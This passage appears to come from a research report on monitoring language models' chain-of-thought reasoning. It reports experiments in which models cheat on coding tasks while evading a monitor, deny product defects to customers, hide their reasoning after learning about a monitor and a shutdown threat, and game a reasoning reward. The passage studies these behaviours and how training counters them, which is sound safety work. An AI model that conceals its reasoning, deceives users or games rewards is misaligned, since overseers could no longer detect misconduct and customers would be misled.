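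The proposal also recommends tracking CoT controllability, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon shows why a developer needs to measure both monitorability and controllability. The company says that Argon is harder to monitor than earlier Gemini models but has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length. A safety case based only on controllability would not have revealed the decline in monitorability.

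The five indicators do not include optimization pressure on the reasoning, because outsiders often can't verify it and companies treat training details as commercially sensitive. Disclosure could therefore show that monitoring had become less effective without showing whether training was responsible. The authors recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, for example through evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could also examine the reward code if they had access to it. Even then, disclosure wouldn't prevent a decline in monitoring. OpenAI reported one for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway.

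Training for informative reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues used to offset a length penalty, also helped with a small coding model that had learned to evade a monitor. Before this training, the model cheated in 86% of attempts and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated in 27% of attempts and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%, mainly because the model switched to reasoning that already led to correct code. The improvement came more from the model cheating less often than from it revealing its cheating.

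Another of their tests is closer to deliberate evasion. A customer-support model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and described how the model would be shut down if the monitor detected concealment. The model's reasoning then became less revealing, although no reward had favoured this. Training the model to give informative reasoning cut denials from 56% to 25% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%. Information about the monitor had made the reasoning less revealing, but nobody established that the model was planning to avoid detection.

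Even so, Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't selectively conceal its reasoning. A model can also game a reward for reasoning that makes its answer predictable. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the same group told gpt-oss-120b during training that the grader used this reward. The share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, but the reward rose only modestly, and the model seldom showed an explicit intention to game it.

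Fu and colleagues instead train models to describe how added information affected their answers. One of their three methods includes a judge's assessment of the reasoning in the reward. That judge rewards disclosure, but the model is still trained to satisfy a particular judge. All three methods generally improved monitorability, though the result can depend on the measure. For one small model trained by a method without such a judge, the score on one task rose by 12 points using the upper limit on recall and fell by 6 using the lower one.
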